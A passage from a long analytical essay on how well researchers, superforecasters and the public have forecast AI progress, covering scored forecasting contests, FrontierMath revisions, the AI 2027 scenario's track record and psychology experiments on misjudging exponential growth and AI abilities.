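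0.95 × √(1/65 + 1/59) ≈ 0.17.

A difference has to be about twice that size to be significant, or a ratio of 1.4. If newcomers typically said 20 years and veterans 28, a test on groups this size would detect the difference only about half the time. The result therefore rules out a gap as large as the one between Hanson's forecast of a century and an ordinary forecast of 20 years, but not a moderate one.

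The survey team's most detailed figures on seniority are about risk rather than timelines. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the share of respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The share was 58% overall, 54% among people with at least five years in their field, 51% among those with at least ten and 48% among those with at least twenty. It also fell with citations, from 62% among people with at least 100 citations to 59% for at least 1,000 and 56% for at least 10,000, but even the most cited group was close to the overall share.

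Researchers who have spent longer in the field may therefore be slightly less worried. But someone can expect powerful AI in ten years and still think it will be safe, so these figures aren't forecasts of capability.

Time in the field is also a poor measure of experience with older computing. Researchers with twenty years in the field in 2023 started in 2003, long after the expert-systems market collapsed. They would be in the same group as people who built expert systems in 1985, and would probably outnumber them. Very senior people were also less likely to answer. Authors with at least 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the overall rate.

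Grace and colleagues asked a question much like Hanson's, about how much of the distance to human level people's areas had covered since they started working in them. They then projected the same pace forward, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years. Hanson's specialists, looking back over two decades, had mostly given answers that implied centuries.

The two groups may have answered differently because they had seen different years. Someone who entered the field in 2018 had seen only fast progress, while Hanson's specialists remembered the 1990s. But Hanson asked his question mainly before 2017, and AI had changed by 2023. Separating the effects of memory and date would require asking veterans and newcomers in the same year. With a median career of five years, most respondents had also worked in the field too briefly to judge whether a fast period was unusual.

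Even a clear difference in forecasts would not show who was more accurate. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else, and nobody can say which group was right until it arrives. The milestones offer a better test. Each got about 250 answers in 2023, so splitting the sample into quarters by time in the field would leave some 60 answers in each. A researcher could check whether the most experienced quarter came closer on the milestones for laundry, essays and mathematics, but the published comparisons of seniority cover only what people predicted.

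### The AAAI poll on scaling

A poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose 1984 conference hosted the "Dark Ages" panel, dealt more directly with current methods. It was part of a March 2025 report on the future of AI research, written by a panel led by Francesca Rossi, the constraint-reasoning specialist who had told Hanson that her field was slowing down. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

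About 67% of the respondents worked in universities and 19% in corporate research. Slightly more than half were in North America. Most named AI as their main field, which includes areas such as planning and logic where researchers had spent careers on methods other than neural networks. Those researchers may have known about real weaknesses in neural networks that enthusiasts overlooked, or they may have undervalued a method that competed with their own, as Sutton's essay would suggest. The overall percentage doesn't show which explanation is right, because it combines all respondents regardless of what they had worked on.

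Someone in the 76% could also expect AGI soon, if they think that scaling will fail but that somebody will invent a better method within five years. The claim is also difficult to score because people disagree about what counts as a current approach. When the report came out, it was already public that language models could be trained to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from which of its attempts succeed. If that method counts, the mathematical results of 2026 are evidence that current approaches could go much further than many researchers expected. But those results are not AGI, so the majority could still be right.

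## Forecasting contests with scored answers

People may never agree whether the AAAI majority was right about scaling. Organisers of forecasting contests try to avoid this problem by asking about things they can look up on a fixed date, such as the best score on a benchmark, so that they can score every forecast.

### Two early contests

In August 2021 a machine-learning group at Berkeley asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each question had $5,000 in prizes.

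| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given almost no probability to MATH and MMLU scores as high as the actual results. They had expected MATH scores to stay below 50% until 2025. But robustness to altered pictures improved more slowly than they expected.

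The forecasters had some excuses. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express on some questions, and the record MATH score came out on the day the question closed. But the organisers had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from a group with a strong track record, which worked without the software's limits. That group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

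Knowing the field did not obviously help. The leader of the Berkeley group that created MATH thought the Hypermind forecasts were aggressive. At least one person had told the group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what programs could do. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, so people close to the subject had just seen programs fail at nearly every problem. The history of other new benchmarks might have been a better guide. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a program can predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. One benchmark can't establish a base rate, but this one does show that a low first score is weak evidence about the score a year later.

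Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of questions in 2019 from Metaculus, a forecasting website. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) tested the forecasts for bias by checking where each result fell within the predicted range. If forecasts are unbiased, about a tenth of results should land in the top tenth of that range, a tenth in the bottom tenth, and so on.

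Taken together, the results were consistent with forecasters having no overall bias. But benchmark scores tended to come out higher than forecast, while computing power and the number of AI papers tended to come out lower, so the errors cancelled out. Benchmark scores are the closest of these measures to capability, so forecasters underestimated capability.

Prieto doubted that some of the other measures had much to do with AI. For example, one question covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The forecasts were also less accurate than is usual for numerical questions on Metaculus, despite the prize money. But forecasts about two years ahead were about as accurate as those for less than a year.

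### Superforecasters and domain experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute held in 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their accuracy in earlier contests, mostly about geopolitics, and domain experts, whom it chose for their professional knowledge. They forecast 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers. On the four main AI questions, participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

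| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but both groups were badly wrong. On that question, the Brier score would be 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters.

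The domain experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately because they generally expect more from new technology than superforecasters do, not because of their expertise in AI. That expectation helps when a technology advances quickly, but it made them less accurate on climate technology. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

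Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or continued the current trend. Such rules are hard to beat on many of the questions, which were about rare events that didn't happen, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than trend extrapolation.

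Geopolitical contests may also have taught superforecasters to expect little change. Most of those questions are answered within months, so forecasters get the fast feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, and they learn that dramatic events usually don't happen. Someone who applied that lesson to AI in 2022 would have underestimated progress, even if they had never used an expert system. This is a guess, because nobody tested whether superforecasters with more geopolitical experience did worse on the AI questions.

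The institute also found almost no link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. So a good short-term record gives little reason to prefer someone's estimate of the long-term risks.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much more accurate on several benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 forecasters through its newsletter and social media, and Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, while the survey was open, so two of the benchmarks below have two starting scores.

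| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks, where 1 matches human experts | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
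| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

For the last column, some forecasters gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average over the seven questions, 77% of the ranges contained it, which is good calibration, though only about a third of the forecasters gave usable ranges.

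The close match on FrontierMath is partly luck, because the errors in forecasts made before and after o3 happened to offset each other. The median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median after o3 was about 10% above it.

Some forecasters pointed out that AI companies tried especially hard to improve their SWE-bench scores. Others thought that scores rise quickly once a benchmark is partly solved. Both arguments were reasonable, but the score stayed below 88%. On Cybench, some forecasters went by how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating the trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because skill at hacking would bring unwelcome attention.

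Forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI was four months old. The true combined total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8 times, so even tripling the correct starting figure would have given too low a forecast, at $19 billion. Forecasters who overestimated public concern had often expected job losses or safety fears to attract more attention.

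Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that it would raise the rating for hacking and 65% for acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only a 30% chance for help with biological and similar weapons, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Many participants had doubted that models could give much useful help to people with only basic training.

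### Why were the benchmark forecasts so good?

Most of these forecasters were new to the field. Although 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, four fifths of those had five years or less. About 15% of the whole group, or some 60 people, had more than five years. The published analysis compares forecasters by when they expected human-level AI, so it doesn't show whether those 60 did better or worse than the rest.

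Half of the survey's respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, as defined by AI Impacts, by 2030, far earlier than most surveyed researchers did. If these respondents had forecast better than the rest, that would suggest that the survey succeeded because it attracted people who believed in fast progress. They did predict higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate. They averaged −0.01 on the survey's scale, against +0.06 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reading an AI newsletter may still have helped all the respondents, but this can't be tested because no group of non-readers answered the same questions.

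The forecasts also covered only about a year, which leaves less time for surprises. The short horizon can't be the whole explanation, because the Hypermind forecasters were predicting less than a year ahead and were still off by 38 points on MATH.

The most plausible explanation is that forecasters had better data by the end of 2024. The Hypermind forecasters had seen only a few results on MATH, all of them poor. By 2025 forecasters had only a few years of language models to study, but these were the kind of system they were forecasting, and many forecasters had already been surprised once.

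### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a continuing survey, in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the panel's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. They make new forecasts every month. Members of the public and 60 superforecasters also take part, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

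The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. AI had scored 94% by September 2026.

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and few of the differences were statistically significant. If experience building computer systems strongly affected forecasts, we would expect computer scientists' forecasts to differ from economists'. This is a weak test of the effect of experience with older technology, though, because many of the computer scientists will have worked only with machine learning.

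Experts also underestimated progress on a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports a late-2025 survey on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

That result is less precise than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the standard error is

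√(0.33 × 0.67 / 15) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percentage points. A reader of the institute's article also pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but had solved three different problems between them. The jump from one to five therefore exaggerates how much AI as a whole had improved. The forecast was still too low, since the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

Participants have since changed their minds, and superforecasters have moved furthest, correcting much of their caution from 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers given nine months apart about AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Level 8 means an effect comparable to that of the most important technology of a century, such as electricity. The average for experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and for superforecasters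 from 7.50 to 7.89. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the date the median expert gave.

Even these newer forecasts may be too low. Experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

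Other LEAP questions depend on opinion. The panel's question about AGI, for example, asks when more than half of the panellists will agree that it exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. Defining AGI by the panel's agreement makes it possible to score forecasts about a vague idea, but those forecasts mix a prediction about AI with a prediction about what panellists will call AGI.

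### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd, who had joined the panel the year before, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Almost nobody foresaw the mathematical results, which surveyed researchers had expected around 2054.

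Forecasters also made errors about deployment. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. They correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on employment or the size of the economy by then.

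Company leaders can see models before release, so their experience is unusually recent and relevant. They also have a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress. People who always predict rapid progress will look most accurate whenever it happens, just as the climate experts would have if hydrogen had become cheap. Todd's comparison covers one period of rapid progress and a few measures that mostly rose together, so it is weak evidence that company leaders are better forecasters in general.

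His account of his own mistakes is more useful. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, and it passed that a year early. He says AI began improving faster in 2024, but he was unsure whether this would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The older data that he says made his forecast too low came from the early 2020s, so even fairly recent experience of machine learning can be out of date.

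Todd's other mistake was thinking of benchmark scores as rising by equal numbers of points. He now considers a doubling from 2% to 4% the same size as one from 10% to 20%.

### Straight lines and log-odds

Todd's rule can't work for high scores, because doubling 60% gives 120%. Forecasters can avoid this by using log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

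ln(p / (1 − p)).

A rise from 10% to 20% adds 0.81 to the log-odds, as does a rise from 80% to 90%. A score whose log-odds grow in equal steps therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%.

FrontierMath is a set of math problems that can take a specialist hours or days, with answers checked by computer. In 2025 the best score rose from 2% to 40.7%. A straight-line forecast adds the same 38.7 points in 2026, for a score of 79%.

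To use log-odds, first convert both scores. For 2%, ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89, and for 40.7%, ln(0.407/0.593) = −0.38. The step is 3.51, and adding it again gives 3.14. Converting back,

1 / (1 + e^(−3.14)) ≈ 0.96,

or 96% by the end of 2026. The score was 94% by September. After nine months the straight line would have reached about 70% and the log-odds curve about 91%.

This looks like a success for log-odds, but two points can't establish it. Any two points fit both curves perfectly, so they give no evidence about which curve is right. The answer also depends heavily on the starting score. OpenAI announced 24% for o3 before the end of 2024, and starting there gives very different forecasts:

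| Score at the end of 2024 | Straight line for the end of 2026 | Equal steps in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 79% | 96% |
| 24%, after o3 | 57% | 60% |

The 24% came from OpenAI's own test, and o3 scored at most about 19% when Epoch AI tested it. It isn't obvious which score a forecast should start from, and a forecaster at the end of 2025 could have defended any figure from 57% to 96%.

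Some independent evidence supports the log-odds scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six models' scores on MMLU and on a harder benchmark, MMLU-Pro. The change from one test to the other was about the same for every model in log-odds, but not in percentage points. But six models are too few to detect a moderate departure from this pattern, and the comparison doesn't show that scores rise by equal steps each year.

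### Three versions of FrontierMath

The FrontierMath scores also come from different versions of the problem set. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI did not finish collecting the original 300 problems in the main set until February 2025, so the 2% score came from an incomplete set. The 40.7% score came from the finished set. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 123 of those problems and removed five, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The 94% score dates from after this revision.

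Before FrontierMath was revised, a model could solve a faulty problem correctly and get no credit. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the models in broadly the same order. Some of the rise from 40.7% to 94% therefore came from more accurate scoring.

A rough calculation limits how much of the rise the faulty problems could explain. In the extreme case, models got no credit on any of the 128 faulty problems, so all their correct answers came from the other 172. They would then have solved 0.407 × 300 = 122 of those, or 71%, and the improvement in 2026 would have been from 71% to 94%. The actual improvement was probably between that and the full rise from 40.7%, because some of the errors may not have affected the marking.

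So the revision could partly explain why the log-odds forecast came so close. The experts who expected 75% by 2030 were also forecasting scores on the old version. If correct marking would have put models at 71% by the end of 2025, these experts were still too pessimistic, because models would have nearly reached their 2030 forecast five years early.

Epoch AI, which ran FrontierMath, underestimated how many of its problems had errors. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. The audit found errors in 42% of the whole benchmark, including the hardest problems. Forecasters had no better information about the error rate than Epoch AI did.

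### Do benchmarks measure progress badly?

Faulty problems are part of a wider objection that benchmark scores are a poor guide to what AI can do. Costa examined the public record for 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, and found that much of it could not support the forecasts people base on it. Only seven systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, which is too few to tell much about how one affects the other. METR supplied 73% of the measurements, so if its tasks are unrepresentative, most of the record has the same fault.

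OSWorld's operators changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, so scores from different months may not be comparable. Benchmarks also tend to contain well-defined tasks with quick feedback, so a model can do well on RE-Bench's short research problems without being able to manage a real project with millions of lines of code.

FrontierMath uses only mathematics problems with a short answer, such as a number or a matrix, so that a computer can mark them. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argued that this might make the scores misleading, since such problems differ from other kinds of mathematics. Models can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument, which they can't do with a proof. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. These were good reasons for doubt in early 2025, but the benchmark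 had not given a false impression of where mathematics was heading, since AI had proved major open theorems by the autumn of 2026.

The objection is stronger against claims about work in general. In the Metaculus results, benchmark scores exceeded forecasts while other measures fell short, which suggests that AI can improve on tests faster than it changes the world. Revenue is evidence against this, because it is not a benchmark and forecasters underestimated it by even more. Customers would be unlikely to pay so much for systems that were good only at tests, though revenue also depends on prices, marketing and hope.

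The contests scored people on how well they predicted the benchmark result itself. Someone who predicted 14% when the result was 33% made an error, even if the benchmark measures nothing important. If the benchmark is bad, though, that error is weaker evidence that the person underestimated AI more broadly.

### Grading AI 2027

Forecasting many things at once can avoid the weakness of a single benchmark. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might develop, drawing on trend extrapolation, war games and experience of working at OpenAI. In their scenario, AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but each author's median date was somewhat later.

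AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for its first nine months with what happened. On quantitative measures, AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, progress that the scenario expected in two years would take about three. For example, the scenario predicted a SWE-bench score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

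The 65% comes from averaging the predictions within each category, such as benchmarks or revenue, and then averaging across the categories. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power.

The scenario therefore predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, while most other forecasters predicted slower progress than occurred. During 2025, the team that wrote it moved its forecasts to later dates, then moved them earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

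In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the rise may be because they dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where the scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred. Their largest error was overestimating public attention, as the AI Digest forecasters also had. They had also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had.

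By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought AI was ahead of the AI 2027 scenario in one important respect: it was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. They worked out this figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

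The estimate covers a single company and is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But in August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The forecasters knew the recent data as well as almost anyone outside the companies, and they were predicting only three months ahead.

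## Experiments on how people judge what AI can do

A contest score shows how far a forecast missed, but not why. To find out why, researchers run experiments that each isolate one mental step, such as continuing a trend or guessing from one answer what else a program can do.

### Underestimating growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue number series that grew exponentially, meaning that they multiplied by the same factor in each equal period. A typical series gave the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for five successive years. Five years later the value should be about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir's (2022) summary of one such experiment, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

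Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe a formula that fits these answers well. If the series really multiplies by e^b each year, people continue it as though it multiplied by

αe^(βb).

Here β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, and α is their general readiness to give large numbers. For most people β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the series above, b = 1, so someone with β = 0.2 and α = 1 would predict 148 × e^(0.2 × 5), or about 400. Even adding the last year's increase five more times would give a higher answer, 613.

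Wagenaar and Sagaria also concluded that neither daily experience with growth processes nor instruction about exponential growth improved people's extrapolations. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, experience mainly raised α, meaning that experienced people were more willing to write down a large number but hardly more sensitive to how fast the series was growing.

More data didn't improve people's forecasts of exponential growth either. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same curve. When the points covered the same five years, students who saw three gave answers about three times as high as students who saw seven, and so came closer to the truth. The psychologists suggested that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers,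 which are smaller when more numbers cover the same period. If so, a person who follows a technology month by month might underestimate its growth more than someone who checks every few years. But the students had 20 seconds per problem and saw all the points at once, unlike people who follow a field for a career.

Changing how the problem is presented works better. Timmers and Wagenaar turned the series upside down, so that the numbers fell towards zero, and the typical β rose to between 0.5 and 0.7. About a quarter of the 35 students now gave correct answers. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked a highly educated group about a disease that starts with about a thousand cases and grows by 26% a day. The median estimate for a month later was 15,000, but the correct answer is about a million. When the same growth was described as doubling every three days, the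 median estimate rose to 256,000, and the share of people who underestimated fell from 90% to 67%.

The pandemic gave everyone some experience of exponential growth, but people still underestimated it. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers et al., 2020) found that Americans underestimated the growth in case numbers over the previous five days by 46%. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) tested 122 people when the news was full of epidemic curves. They still underestimated growth badly on ordinary graphs, but did much better on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value.

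Simple teaching can reduce the error. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes how Lammers and colleagues helped some participants by breaking the calculation into short steps. In Wagenaar's experiments, going year by year had made no difference. The results probably differ because Lammers's participants knew the doubling time and could calculate, while Wagenaar's had to judge the growth rate by eye.

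None of these experiments were about AI, but some measures of AI have grown roughly exponentially. Suppose the longest time horizon of any AI system doubles every six months and has just reached one hour. If the doubling continues, the horizon will be 64 hours in three years. A person who adds the latest half-year's gain of 30 minutes six times will predict four hours. Professional forecasters usually avoid this mistake by plotting the figures on a logarithmic scale. They still have to decide whether the trend will continue, whereas people in the number-series experiments were told to assume that it would.

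### Judging a machine as if it were a person

People often have to guess what a system can do from a few examples. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how they do this. Each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, with questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

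Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not lead people to revise their judgments. A model that correctly answers a question about a television comedy is not obviously better or worse at arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small program to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used it to choose most of the later questions. The program predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one, which suggests that wrong answers matter more.

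People were consistent in how they revised their beliefs about a model's abilities, but the revisions could be badly wrong. For example, after seeing a model work out an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, worked out the economic quantity correctly but got the arithmetic wrong.

A more capable model can give worse results in use when people misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question. But a user who sees it solve multivariable problems may also give it single-variable ones and get wrong answers, while nobody would give the first model any calculus.

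Vafa and colleagues report that this happened with larger models when mistakes had serious consequences, but their evidence is thin. They scored eight models on how well performance matched people's expectations. When a user would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure of its answer, GPT-4 scored lowest, but the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. They calculated these scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using the program's predictions of what people would believe. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, by a wider margin.

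Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested a more specific idea, that people expect whatever is hard for humans to be hard for AI. They call this human projection. In their model, a person's idea of how hard a task is for AI is

λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for AI),

where λ runs from 0, for someone who sees the AI's difficulties accurately, to 1, for someone who goes entirely by human difficulty.

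Projection affects what people learn from a mistake. Suppose a strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak student solves 80% and 10%. You meet a student who is equally likely to be either. If the student fails a hard problem, the chance that they are strong falls from 50% to 31%. If they fail an easy one, it falls to 5%. This reasoning is sound for students, but if a machine's chance of failing doesn't depend on how hard a problem is for humans, you learn no more about the machine from a failure on an easy problem than from a failure on a hard one.

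Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for the average adult, and did about equally well on the problems adults found easy and the ones they found hard. Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 people to predict another person's. Those predicting ChatGPT still expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for people, though their predictions fell with difficulty only about half as steeply as predictions for a person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

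Even with feedback, some people did not learn when to use an AI. In another experiment, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use humans for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. At the end, 34% of those who had worked with a chatty AI with a name wanted to use it for everything, compared with 15% of those who had worked with the same AI presented as a "black box". The feedback met Kahneman and Klein's standard for speed and clarity, but 60 rounds may not have been enough practice.

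The economists also ran a test outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that gives advice to parents. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. All the mistakes were equally useless as answers, but some were closer to what a person might say. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the less human mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. Few went on to use the chatbot: 3.3% (about 15 people) in one group and 1.3% (about 6) in the other.

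*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted an AI's choices partly from what people in general would choose and partly from what they themselves would choose. The experiment could separate these two influences.

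Human projection could explain forecasts that were wrong in either direction. It may be one reason surveyed researchers expected research mathematics to take AI so long. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry" may also decide that it can't be trusted with anything harder. But the participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public judging an existing system, rather than experts predicting the next one. The systems were also old. A leading model of 2026 would get nearly all of the school problems right, so there would be little for people to misjudge.

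People are sometimes right to assume that what is hard for them is hard for AI. METR's measurements of AI agents rely on the finding that tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI too. A veteran of older computing might even make this assumption less than a newcomer, because they have seen computers do sums perfectly but fail to recognise a cat.

### A trial with experienced programmers

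In METR's 2025 trial, software developers were too optimistic about how much time AI would save them. METR recruited 16 developers with an average of about five years' experience on the large open-source projects they worked on. They listed 246 real tasks for those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each task, and paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the Claude models of early 2025.

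The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%. The sample was small, and the statistical uncertainty ranged from almost no slowdown to nearly 40%, but even almost no slowdown would have been far from the savings that all three groups predicted.

After finishing the work, the developers in METR's study still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Each developer did a given task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. They could notice that they were typing less, but it was harder to add up the minutes they spent writing prompts, waiting, and checking suggestions, fewer than half of which they accepted. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, they had plenty of practice but poor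 feedback on whether AI saved them time.

The developers' long experience was with their own projects. This may be one reason AI helped so little, since they already had knowledge of the code that the assistant lacked. More than half had never used Cursor. Neither fact explains why the outside experts were even more optimistic.

The trial measured how much the models helped particular people on large projects with high standards, not what the models could do alone. Reading the result as proof that AI could not program would repeat the mistake people made with expert systems.

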